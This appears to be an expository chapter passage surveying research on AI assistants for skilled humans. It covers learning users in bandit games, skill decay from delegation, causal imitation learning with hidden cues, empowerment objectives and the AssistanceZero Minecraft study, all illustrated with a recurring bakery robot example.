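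In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the user estimates her own preferences from what she has consumed, so she judges unfamiliar items unreliably. She may turn down the item that would suit her best because she has tried nothing like it, and so never learn that it suits her. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is between 0 and ½ and is larger the more slowly she learns. Leaving constants aside, the average loss per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 for a fast learner (γ near 0) and 0.1 for a slow one (γ = 0.25). If her estimates never converge to her true preferences, the loss per round does not shrink.

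### Real people at the slot machines

All of these humans are simulated, which Chan and colleagues list among their main limitations. This matters because, in their table, the ε-greedy learner gained only when the robot had the right model of her. If real people learn in some other way, the theorems about win-stay, lose-shift still hold, but we can't infer from the simulations how much a robot would help a person.

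An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gives an idea of what real people do. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play 30 rounds with six arms. The roles were different here. The program suggested an arm, the person chose, and both saw the payoff. One program gave a bonus to arms it had rarely tried, and another shrank this bonus to zero as the game neared its end. Playing alone, the two had almost the same regret, 23 and 22, but people paired with the second did 6 points better than people paired with the first. People paired with a much worse program, which had a regret of 36 on its own, did about as well as those paired with the first.

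People changed their choice to match a suggestion only about once in 30 rounds, but the suggestions affected what they chose later. Twenty-one people explored early and then settled down, while 31 kept exploring at a steady rate. Each group tended to do best with a program that explored the way they did. A robot trained on one group could easily misinterpret the other group's behavior.

People may also misjudge the payoffs they receive. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a human who overweights losses and unlikely outcomes. The robot sees which kind of outcome occurred but not its value to her, and it knows the exact form of her bias. Where the risky arm was better, the robot raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a gain that was not quite significant, while an unbiased player averaged 100.4. Where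 the safe arm was better, the robot lowered her average return from 161.4 to 159.2. The robot treats her caution as a mistake, but a baker's caution about a new flour might well come from something she has noticed and the robot hasn't.

### Experience in place of an oracle

The assistive bandit removes the utility oracle, so the human can no longer look up the value of an option, but the feedback she gets instead is nearly as convenient. Each payoff is a noisy but unbiased sample of what she truly values. She receives it immediately, reads it correctly, and knows which arm produced it.

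Some skilled work comes close to meeting the assumption of clean feedback. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that whether to trust a professional's intuition depends on how predictable her surroundings are and on her opportunity to learn their regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise grows out of immediate, accurate feedback, which only a predictable task can provide. A baker who cuts open a loaf an hour after shaping it is fairly well placed to learn this way, unlike someone who hires staff and sees only how the people she chose turned out. The assumption therefore fits the trades in which intuition is most reliable, and fits badly where people have plenty of experience but little skill.

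Even an environment that gives clear feedback can stop doing so once a machine starts to help. The human in the assistive bandit always sees which arm the robot pulled, but a driver whose steering is blended with a computer's can't separate her own input from the computer's. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximal State Nudging* that a learner in this position may credit a good result to her own wrong input and so learn the mistake.

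The bandit also has no distinct situations, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The arms are the same every morning, so the human can only learn how to rank them. A skill, in the sense of a reliable mapping from situations to good actions, requires situations that differ. The baker in this model can learn that she prefers rye, but she can't learn to tell when dough is ready.

Her knowledge consists of a few averages that she could recite, so it isn't tacit in any deep sense. The robot has to infer them from her suggestions only because it isn't allowed to ask her. If she could say "good" or "bad" after each round, the robot would have every payoff, and the pair would do as well as the best bandit player. However, unlike the standard game, the model can represent a person who needs to act before she has any knowledge for a machine to learn from.

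### When the skill itself changes

In the assistive bandit, the human gathers evidence but never gets better at using it. A real person's ability changes with practice, and an assistant affects how much practice she gets.

Several experiments suggest that help can leave people less able on their own. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve ordering puzzles before, during and after a period in which most of them could pay for hints that were always right. Those who had asked for hints later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute without help, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave only weak evidence in the same direction. How often people asked mattered less than the share of time they spent thinking for themselves. A randomised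 trial by Shen and Tamkin, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), provides stronger evidence. Among 52 software developers, those who used AI while learning scored 17% lower on a later test without it.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model (*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, 2026), a person's skill rises when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them, and she delegates more whenever the AI's results are better than her own. If the share she delegates were fixed, her skill would settle at a single level. Because the share adapts, there are two stable outcomes, and she ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or with no skill and delegating everything. A small difference at the start can decide which outcome she reaches, and a more capable AI makes the second more likely. This resembles the case of the baker who gave up on rye, except that this person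 loses the ability to do the work. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds a similar pair of outcomes, but finds that the low-skill one disappears if people keep practicing enough while they work with AI.

Practice therefore gives a machine a reason to defer that the off-switch game leaves out. Suppose the bakery robot is 80% sure that each batch of dough is ready, so loading it without asking is worth 2.0. Deferring to an apprentice who misjudges dough 40% of the time is worth only 1.44, so a robot that considers one batch at a time will never ask her. But if handling 20 batches would bring her error rate down to 10%, deferring to her would be worth 2.76 per batch from then on. Deferring during the 20 practice batches loses 11.2 in total compared with loading without asking, and her better judgement makes up that loss within the next 15 batches.

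In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) model coaching as a game in which the coach has to infer the learner's hidden skill level from how she performs. The learner's reward is how well the task goes with the coach's help. The coach's reward is how well she would do from then on without help. They argue that this can't be an assistance game, because the two players have different payoffs.

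That seems true of the learner they describe, who cares only about the task in front of her. A learner who wanted to become good at the task would share the coach's aim, and her skill could then be part of the state in an ordinary assistance game. But an assistant that expected to always be there would have little reason to teach her unless the shared payoff included some value for her doing the task alone. Wang and colleagues add that value directly.

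They tested the coach with 33 people, mostly beginners, who steered a simulated racing drone through 12 gates. The coach mixed an expert program's commands with the learner's, giving novices more help and changing the amount sharply around the gates. After about 40 minutes of training, lap times without help had fallen by 27.9% with this coach, 11.3% with a coach that withdrew its help on a fixed schedule, and 6.2% with an assistant that only prevented failures. With 11 people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant, and no group practised without help for comparison.

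Srivastava and colleagues did include people who practised alone. Their system steers learners towards situations where help most affects their performance, and reduces its help there. In a racing simulator study with 30 people, it improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but had more than twice as many collisions while training, and their driving stayed less smooth and less like an expert's. Both studies tested people straight after training, so neither shows whether the skill lasts.

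Both systems also start with an expert, either a program or recorded human driving, that already performs the task well. To train their coach, Wang and colleagues simulated learners whose skill is a single number measuring how reliably they pick the actions the expert program rates highly. This suits a beginner who wants to fly a known course faster, but a real learner might notice something the expert program has missed, which no simulated learner can do. The coach estimates a learner's skill from how quickly she passes each gate, so its estimate would rise if she found a faster line, but it would still give her spoken cues to steer as the expert program does.

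## Copying an expert whose cues the learner cannot see

The machines described so far try to work out what a person wants. A machine could instead learn to do what she does. A robot that watches a baker for long enough might pick up her skill without learning what makes bread good. Whether this works depends mostly on whether the robot can see the cues she responds to.

In imitation learning, a program learns a policy from a recording of the situations an expert faced and the action she took in each, without seeing any reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, estimates how often she takes each action in each recorded situation and then acts with the same frequencies. With enough data, it reproduces her behaviour if the recording contains everything she acted on. If the recording leaves something out, the program can learn only her average behaviour in each recorded situation. *Guided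 Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher who acts on information the learner lacks "inimitable".

### Loading half the trays

Take again the baker who can feel whether the dough is ready, which it is half the time, and so earns 2 on average. A robot watches through a camera, in which ready and unready dough look the same. All it can learn is that she loads half the time. If it copies that frequency, it loads at random and, at +4 for ready dough and −6 for unready, earns

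½ × (½ × 4 − ½ × 6) = −0.5.

The robot would do better to leave the oven empty, which earns 0, the most it can earn without feeling the dough. By copying the baker, it earns 2.5 less than she does. Of that gap, 2 is the value of her being able to feel the dough, and the other 0.5 is lost because the robot copies the variation in her behaviour without having her reason for it.

A partly informed robot suffers a similar loss. If it has a sensor that correctly tells ready from unready dough with probability q, behavioural cloning copies how often she loaded after each reading, which is q after "ready" and 1 − q after "unready". The robot then earns 2 − 10q(1 − q) on average.

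| Sensor accuracy (q) | Copying her frequencies | Making the best use of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Cloning does better than leaving the oven empty only if the sensor is right more than about 72% of the time. At 80% accuracy, the robot still loads one in five of the trays that the sensor reads as "unready". A robot that had the payoffs would not load any of these trays, but an imitator does not have them.

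### When a missing cue does harm

A confounder is a hidden factor that affects both an action and its outcome. The dough's readiness is one, since it determines both whether the baker loads the dough and how the bread turns out. Every tray she loaded came out well, so loading looks safe to anyone who doesn't know how she chose the trays.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film traffic from above. The films show each car's speed and position but not the tail lights, which drivers react to. In a simplified numerical version, the human driver always scores 1 and a perfect clone scores 0.5.

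Zhang and colleagues determine when imitation is possible from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. They first delete the arrows that leave the expert's action, so that the action no longer influences the outcome. They then look for a set of factors, all visible to the learner before it acts, such that once these are known, the expert's action gives no further information about the outcome. They prove that the diagram and the recordings guarantee a match with the expert's performance if and only if such a set exists. The learner should then take each action as often as the expert does given those factors.

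The baker fails this test. Even with the effect of loading removed, her decision to load would still indicate that the dough was ready, and nothing visible to the camera accounts for that. If she instead loaded whenever a certain song came on the radio, a robot that couldn't hear the radio could load at the same rate and get the same poor results. A missing cue does harm only if it also bears on the outcome. Imitation can still succeed in particular cases that fail the test, and Zhang and colleagues also give a procedure that sometimes finds a matching policy using the measured frequencies.

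*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to several decisions in a row. A later decision can sometimes make up for an earlier one that the learner couldn't copy, provided it relies on information that the earlier mistake hasn't affected. In one example, a self-driving car with cameras but no microphone learns from a driver who reacts to car horns, and the positions of the surrounding cars fully determine whether a horn sounds. With cameras on all sides, the car can work out what the driver heard and match her score of 1, but without side cameras no policy earns more than 0.5. Similarly, a robot that couldn't feel the dough could still copy the baker if it could measure flour, temperature and rising time, and those three fully determined when the dough was ready.

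### A compass that works only in training

The test can also show that a learner should ignore something it sees. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot walking through a maze in a wind the learner can't observe. The expert sees which way the robot's body is facing, but the learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. Tagor and colleagues ran four learning algorithms in two versions each, one that used every available reading and one that left out the compass, based on the causal diagram.

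In the medium-sized maze, the expert reached the goal 88% of the time. The versions without the compass reached it between 74% and 91% of the time, and the versions with the compass never did. Both had performed about equally well in training, where the compass had sometimes seemed to help. The compass reading predicted the expert's actions well as long as the wind followed the same pattern as in the recordings, but it led the robot into walls when the pattern changed. Testing an imitator under the conditions in which the expert worked therefore can't show whether it has learned her skill or something merely correlated with it.

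Without the compass, the learner still lacked the expert's view of its orientation, so strictly speaking the condition for perfect imitation still failed. The remaining readings were enough for this maze, but in a larger one, where the expert succeeded 56% of the time, the versions without the compass had success rates from 7% to 59%.

The method also needs someone to supply the diagram. This is easy in a simulation whose designers added the wind themselves. It is harder in a bakery, because the baker may use cues she can't describe, and the diagram is most likely to lack arrows for those cues.

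### A new sensor and old recordings

Sometimes the learner can see the cue but the recordings lack it. Suppose the bakery buys a probe that sorts dough into soft and firm, one of which is the ready kind, but the old recordings contain no probe readings. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation. The learner sees the factor missing from the recordings, called the context, whenever it acts. It can try actions in the real environment, but it gets no reward signal.

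If half the batches are soft, the recordings fit a policy of loading the soft dough and a policy of loading the firm dough equally well. One policy earns 2, while the other loads only unready dough and earns ½ × (−6) = −3. If 70% of batches were soft, the recordings would show which policy the baker followed, because she would have loaded 70% of batches under one and 30% under the other. But if the recordings date from summer and the robot starts work in winter, the mix may have changed, and a loading rate of 70% no longer shows which kind she preferred.

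Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that two expert policies can produce identical recordings even when one is the best possible and the other the worst. This can happen whenever the context has no effect on what the learner sees next, the distribution of contexts may have shifted by an unknown amount, and there are at least as many contexts as actions.

They also prove that when the reward depends only on what is visible, any policy that reproduces the visible record is optimal, as long as the recordings cover every context the learner will meet. If the bakery's camera also films the finished loaves, the baker's record contains no flat ones. A robot that loads firm dough and gets flat loaves has departed from her record, and it can correct itself without anyone telling it that flat loaves are bad.

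In a simulated recommender system, the imitator reached the best possible score from 100 recordings when the mix of users stayed the same. Its score fell as the mix changed. When the new mix was the mirror image of the old one, the imitator ended up with a catastrophic policy, even though it had succeeded by the measure it was trained on.

### Working out the cue from what happens next

A learner that never sees the cue may still be able to infer it. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, consider drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down on a road that looks clear. A self-driving car without the forecast could infer the ice from how it handles. But it could also wrongly conclude that there is no ice because it is driving fast, and in the recordings only drivers on safe roads drove fast. The car makes this mistake,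 which they call causal delusion, when it treats its own actions as if the expert had chosen them.

Their test problem shows the size of the mistake. One of five slot-machine arms is the right one for the whole episode. The expert knows which and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. The right arm gives a positive signal with probability ¾, the others with probability ¼. Suppose a clone tries an arm at random and gets a negative signal. The signal divides the odds that this arm is right by three, but the clone also counts its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies them by six. Its belief in the arm therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3. After five failures on the same arm, it would be 8/9. A learner that ignored its own pulls would lower its belief to 1/13 after the first failure.

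Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues call the resulting behaviour latching in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In some versions of the problem, their clone kept pulling the first arm it had tried, and after 2,000 steps it was still right only one time in five. They prove that a learner that trains by acting in the environment can eventually match the expert's average performance if a long enough history reveals the context and the learner can recover from its early mistakes.

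Vuorio and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the expert to be available during training. The learner explores on its own and models how the hidden factor affects what happens next. It uses this model to estimate the hidden factor in each recording of the expert, then learns what she does for each value of that factor. In two of three simulated control tasks, it did as well as a learner that could keep asking the expert what she would do, and in the third it came close.

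All of this assumes that the hidden factor stays the same throughout an episode. For example, a bakery might use one delivery of flour for a week, and that flour might make all the dough rise slowly. The baker can tell from the first handful, and the robot can find out by spoiling a few loaves. But if readiness varies independently from batch to batch, the robot can't learn anything about today's dough from yesterday's loaves.

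### Cues the expert sees and noise she doesn't

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lets the hidden factors change over time and distinguishes those the expert sees from those she doesn't. In the paper's example, airline staff set profit margins using what they know about holidays and events. Operating costs, which they don't know at the time, also affect the final price. A learner that sees only past prices should copy the staff's response to a holiday but not the effect of a jump in costs, because the staff didn't choose that effect.

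To tell the two apart, they assume that the noise adds to the expert's chosen action and that its influence disappears after k steps. History from at least k steps ago is then independent of the current noise but may still carry information about the holiday. The learner uses that older history to predict the current situation and action, and fits its policy to the predictions. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

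The policy it aims for is the average of what the expert would do, given the visible history. Shao and colleagues prove that over T steps its total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T² × (cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the learning error, ν is larger when the older history predicts the present less well, and c measures how sensitive the outcome is to noise. δ bounds how much the history leaves unknown about the cues the expert sees. More recordings can reduce ε but not δ. In the paper's ticket-pricing simulation, hidden demand changed about every 30 steps. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the history was so out of date that the method did little better than one that ignored demand.

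If each batch is independent, the robot cannot tell from the history whether today's dough is ready. The baker loads half the time on average, so the policy closest to her actions does too. It again scores −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

### Which cues keep the expert needed

A cue can therefore be hidden and still recoverable. The learner can infer the driver's horn from its causes, and the ice and the slow flour from their effects. A cue is unrecoverable if it matters to the outcome, changes from one decision to the next, and leaves no trace the learner can observe before acting. The readiness of each batch is unrecoverable for a robot with only a camera.

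While the robot is still working out a recoverable cue, the baker can save it some spoiled loaves. Once it has worked the cue out, she has nothing to add about it, just as with a θ that the machine has learned. Only an unrecoverable cue gives a lasting reason to keep her involved. Asking her about it stays worthwhile however many years of recordings the robot has, until someone builds a sensor that detects the cue.

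This distinction differs from the one between tacit and explicit knowledge, so an expert's inability to explain a skill is a poor guide to whether a machine can take it over. The baker may be unable to describe how slow flour feels, yet the robot can learn to recognise it from the loaves. If a customer phones to cancel this morning's order, the baker could tell the robot in a few words, but a robot that only watches her would have no way to know.

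### An expert who adapts to the learner

None of these models is an assistance game, because the expert behaves as she would if nobody were learning from her. Several groups have studied experts that do adapt, using programs as both teacher and student. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalises the teacher for actions that the student can't predict from its own observations. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) goes further and trains the teacher to act only on information that the student can also see.

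In one task, the student has to reach one of four corners of a grid without knowing which. An ordinary teacher sees the target and walks straight to it, and a student that clones this teacher succeeds 24% of the time. The restricted teacher has to search, and its student succeeds every time. In another task, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, but the student sees only those ahead. Cloning the ordinary teacher succeeds 12% of the time. The restricted teacher learns to turn and look, and its student always succeeds. Penalising the teacher gave success rates of 37% and 74% on the two tasks.

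In both tasks, though, the student had another way to get the information. A program that learned by trial and error from the student's view alone also succeeded every time. By contrast, a baker who used only what the robot's camera shows would have to stop feeling the dough, and could then earn at most 0. The robot could copy her perfectly, but it would also earn at most 0.

She could adapt more usefully by continuing to feel the dough and making the result visible, for example by putting ready trays on the left-hand rack. Even her reach towards a tray might be enough. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes policies that take into account an agent's intended action, because it can carry information found nowhere else. A robot that loaded whatever she reached for would earn the full 2, but only on mornings when she was there.

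## Helping a skilled person without inferring a reward

A robot that can't copy the baker's touch can still help her use it. It can clear the bench and bring trays within reach without knowing what she is baking or how she judges the dough. Some researchers build assistants on this idea. Others keep the assistance game but replace its model of a rational human with one trained on recordings of people at work.

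### Measuring what a person can bring about

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, made it the aim of an assistant. In a state s,

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

A is the sequence of actions the person takes next, and S′ is the state she ends up in. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing A reveals about S′. The maximum is over every way she could choose her actions. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. A baker who can slide a tray onto any of four shelves has 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot that clears four more shelves raises this to 3. The formula contains no reward, so the robot doesn't need to know which shelf she wants.

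Du and colleagues first compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks surround a person, and an assistant can move them but can't see where she is trying to go. These are the results when she starts in the centre:

| What the assistant does | She reaches her goal | Average steps when she does |
|---|---|---|
| Infers her goal from two candidates that include it | 100% | 2.6 |
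| Infers her goal from two candidates that don't | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers her goal from every square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the person was heading for. She then waited beside it, so the assistant learned nothing new about her goal and left the block in place. Raising her empowerment avoided this failure but took nearly twice as many steps as inferring her goal from the right candidates.

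They then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely their end points spread. Adding this measure to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly because the copilot learned to steady the craft. The copilot still had a goal, since the rest of its reward depended on landing at the right site. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

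### A version that scales

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the maximum with what they call effective empowerment:

𝓔 = E[Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)].

Here aₜ is the human's action at time t, sₜ is the current state, s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and γ is the discount factor. This quantity measures only the influence of what she actually does while working with this robot, whereas the earlier one measures the most influence she could have.

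To estimate how much a person's action affects what happens later, a neural network learns to tell states that actually followed from states picked at random, once with her action as an input and once without it. The more this input helps the network tell them apart, the more the action mattered, and the robot receives the difference between the two results as its reward.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitated human players took the human's role. The table gives average scores.

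| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the robot waited for the human to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Following the human's choice is reasonable when she may know what she is doing. The comparison with the other methods is less impressive than it looks, because those methods rarely beat a robot that moved at random and no real people took part.

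### Goals spread evenly over states

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. If the human is Boltzmann-rational and γ is close enough to 1, then

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is about 2.72 and J is her average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising her effective empowerment therefore raises a floor under her average reward. The floor is J ≥ (e/β)√𝓔, so for a given amount of empowerment it is lower when she chooses more reliably. With 𝓔 at 0.25, she gets at least 0.5 if β is 2.72 but only 0.05 if β is ten times as large. The theorem promises least to the person who chooses best.

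J is an average over all the reward functions she might have, and the proof needs an assumption about how likely each one is. Myers and colleagues call this assumption skill coverage, where "skill" means any behaviour aimed at some set of states, not expertise. It requires the possible rewards to be spread evenly over the states of the world, so that she is equally likely to value any state. In a bakery, she would be as likely to want the dough on the floor as in the oven. A robot could therefore raise J considerably without giving much help to someone who wants bread.

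The argument also works for other distributions if the objective includes a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. But then somebody has to know which states those are, and the method was meant to avoid needing that knowledge. The theorem also assumes that, given unlimited time, the human could reach any state from any other. This is false when an action can't be undone, such as burning a loaf of bread.

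### Options she doesn't need

Myers and colleagues give having a child as an example of a goal that conflicts with empowerment. A family has fewer holiday options afterwards, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising the original empowerment measure leaves a person unable to reach her goal. She has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can either make all four goals reachable or block them all and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, she has eight choices at each step, counting doing nothing, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂8 = 9 bits. If the goals are reachable, there are only 13 possible outcomes,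 because she can reach one of four goals at one of three times or reach none. Her empowerment is then only log₂13 ≈ 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximises empowerment gives her the switches.

Effective empowerment avoids this mistake. Someone pursuing her goal has no reason to touch the switches, so she actually exercises 0 bits of influence with the board and 2 bits with real help. But effective empowerment can't detect a second fault that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe. Suppose a baker's oven has one button for light loaves and one for dark, and each works 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, the baker's choice of button has as much influence as before, but she never gets the loaf she wants. A real baker would notice and press the other button. The proof assumes that she keeps pressing the same one, which is more plausible when the controls are complicated.

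Extra options also do little for a person who can't use them well. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals, given a model of the mistakes she makes. A Boltzmann-rational person who wants one of k options gets it with probability

exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1).

Their measure raises this probability to a power ζ, adds up the results for all k options and takes the logarithm. The best number of options is then about (exp(β) − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, the value they favour, this gives:

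| β | Chance of getting what she wants from ten options | Best number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | about 2 |
| 2 | 45% | about 6 |
| 3 | 69% | about 19 |

A robot that maximised the original kind of empowerment would offer as many options as it could, whatever her β.

More control can also help the unskilled. One of the simulated pilots that Du and colleagues tested pressed the wrong control 30% of the time. It landed 12% of the time alone, 9% with an ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowering one. A steadier craft gave this pilot time to recover from its errors, whereas a longer menu would only have given it more ways to make them. Even with the empowering copilot, it did much worse than the pilot without this fault, which landed 58% of the time alone.

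Helping one person can also take options away from someone else, as when a robot clears one baker's bench by putting the trays on another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that moves boxes around a grid to empower its user while a bystander works nearby. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the set-up.

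### When an expert becomes predictable

A skilled person's effective empowerment can drop to zero when the robot can predict her choices. Suppose the bakery robot has only a camera. The baker loads half the batches, and her choice determines whether there is bread in the oven an hour later, so it carries one bit of information about the future. If the robot also gets a sensor that reads the dough perfectly, her choice follows from the reading and carries no further information. Her effective empowerment for that decision is then zero, even though she influences the bread as much as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a person who pursues a known goal without randomness generates no information of this kind.

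In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use this property to train coding assistants. If a programmer's next lines are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence, so the assistant should write them and stop where she has a real choice to make. To build the training data, they cut off existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of the code that followed, at each possible length. The assistant then learned to produce the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold.

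Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Afterward, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other, and deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 13. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long. Some of the preference may therefore come from fewer and shorter interruptions. The study did not measure whether people solved more problems, and all the tasks were competitive programming puzzles.

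Predictability is only a rough guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name can be hard to guess but unimportant, while an expert's most important check may be easy to predict because she makes it in the same place every time. In the study with people, the threshold also allowed completions with a probability of only about 6%, so the assistant could make completions that were far from obvious.

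### Learning how people build

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, keep the hidden reward and focus on modelling how people act on it. In their game, a person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The reward parameter θ is a complete house plan that only the person sees. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

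They first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a policy by trial and error. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly loses points by placing blocks, so this one learned to build almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches ahead by simulating moves, for which it needs to know the rules and the score. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are right, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network with four outputs:

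- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how many points the pair can still expect
- which type of block belongs at each position
- what the person will do next

To evaluate a possible action, the program samples a likely reply from the person, estimates the points from its predictions about the plan, and continues from the resulting state. It repeats this many times and favours the actions that turn out best. The network then learns from the results of the search and from how the game went. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's work from 200 block actions to 158. Once trained, it did just as well with the search switched off.

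### Where the human model comes from

The assistant needs a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models for this role. Two had learned to maximise the reward. Three were clones, trained to imitate five people recorded building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included help from an experienced player. The last three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions starting from a clone's predictions. The table shows the better reward-maximiser, and the clone and piKL model trained on all the recordings. Prediction error measures how poorly each model predicted the actions of people building alone.

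| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximiser | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximiser works much faster than people and in a different way. The clone acts like a person at each step, but its small errors add up and slow it down. piKL, which adds search to the clone, corrects most of this. Assistants trained with the piKL human models were the most helpful across all eight models, and those trained with reward-maximisers were the least. An assistant therefore needs a realistic model of how people work even when it has the right set of possible goals.

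Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

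### What the model captures and what the screen supplies

The cloned human model captures the order in which people work, which a reward function leaves out. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the person's previous action from the model's input, its prediction error rose from 1.89 to 2.40. People's next action evidently depends on their last one as well as on the plan and the state of the house. Because the model also retains information about earlier steps, it can in principle adjust to how skilled a particular player seems.

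Participants copied houses from an earlier project in which other people had built whatever they liked. They saw the plan for each house on the screen as a transparent blueprint laid over the building site, so they didn't have to imagine the house or decide whether it looked right. The human model is therefore a model of people copying a blueprint, with θ as one of its inputs.

What a correction means depends on whether the builder already has a plan. When someone with a blueprint breaks a block, the block was wrong. Someone who works out what she wants as she builds might break a block because she has just had a better idea, or to see how the wall looks without it. An assistant trained on people following blueprints could respond by tearing down the rest of the wall while she is still thinking about it.

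### Where the skill sits

An assistant that raises a person's empowerment leaves her to apply her own skill. It doesn't need to represent what she knows, so it can help her even when no one has managed to record her knowledge. For the same reason, it can't tell useful help from useless help unless its measure of empowerment includes something about her goals or competence, as Heitzig and Potham's does.

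With AssistanceZero, the person still holds the plan, but the assistant trains with a model that includes how she works. This lets it take over a quarter of the building work instead of only removing obstacles. It also makes the help depend on how the people in the recordings worked, so the assistant can mistake a more skilled person's actions for signs that she wants something else.

Suppose 80% of the bakers in a robot's recordings used the top shelf for loaves they wanted dark, and 20% used it for loaves they wanted light. Today's baker wants dark loaves but uses the bottom shelf because she has noticed it is running hotter. A robot that started with even odds between dark and light now gives dark a probability of 0.2 and turns the oven down. An empowering robot would keep both shelves clear and leave the oven to her. She would get her dark loaves but have to do all the baking herself.

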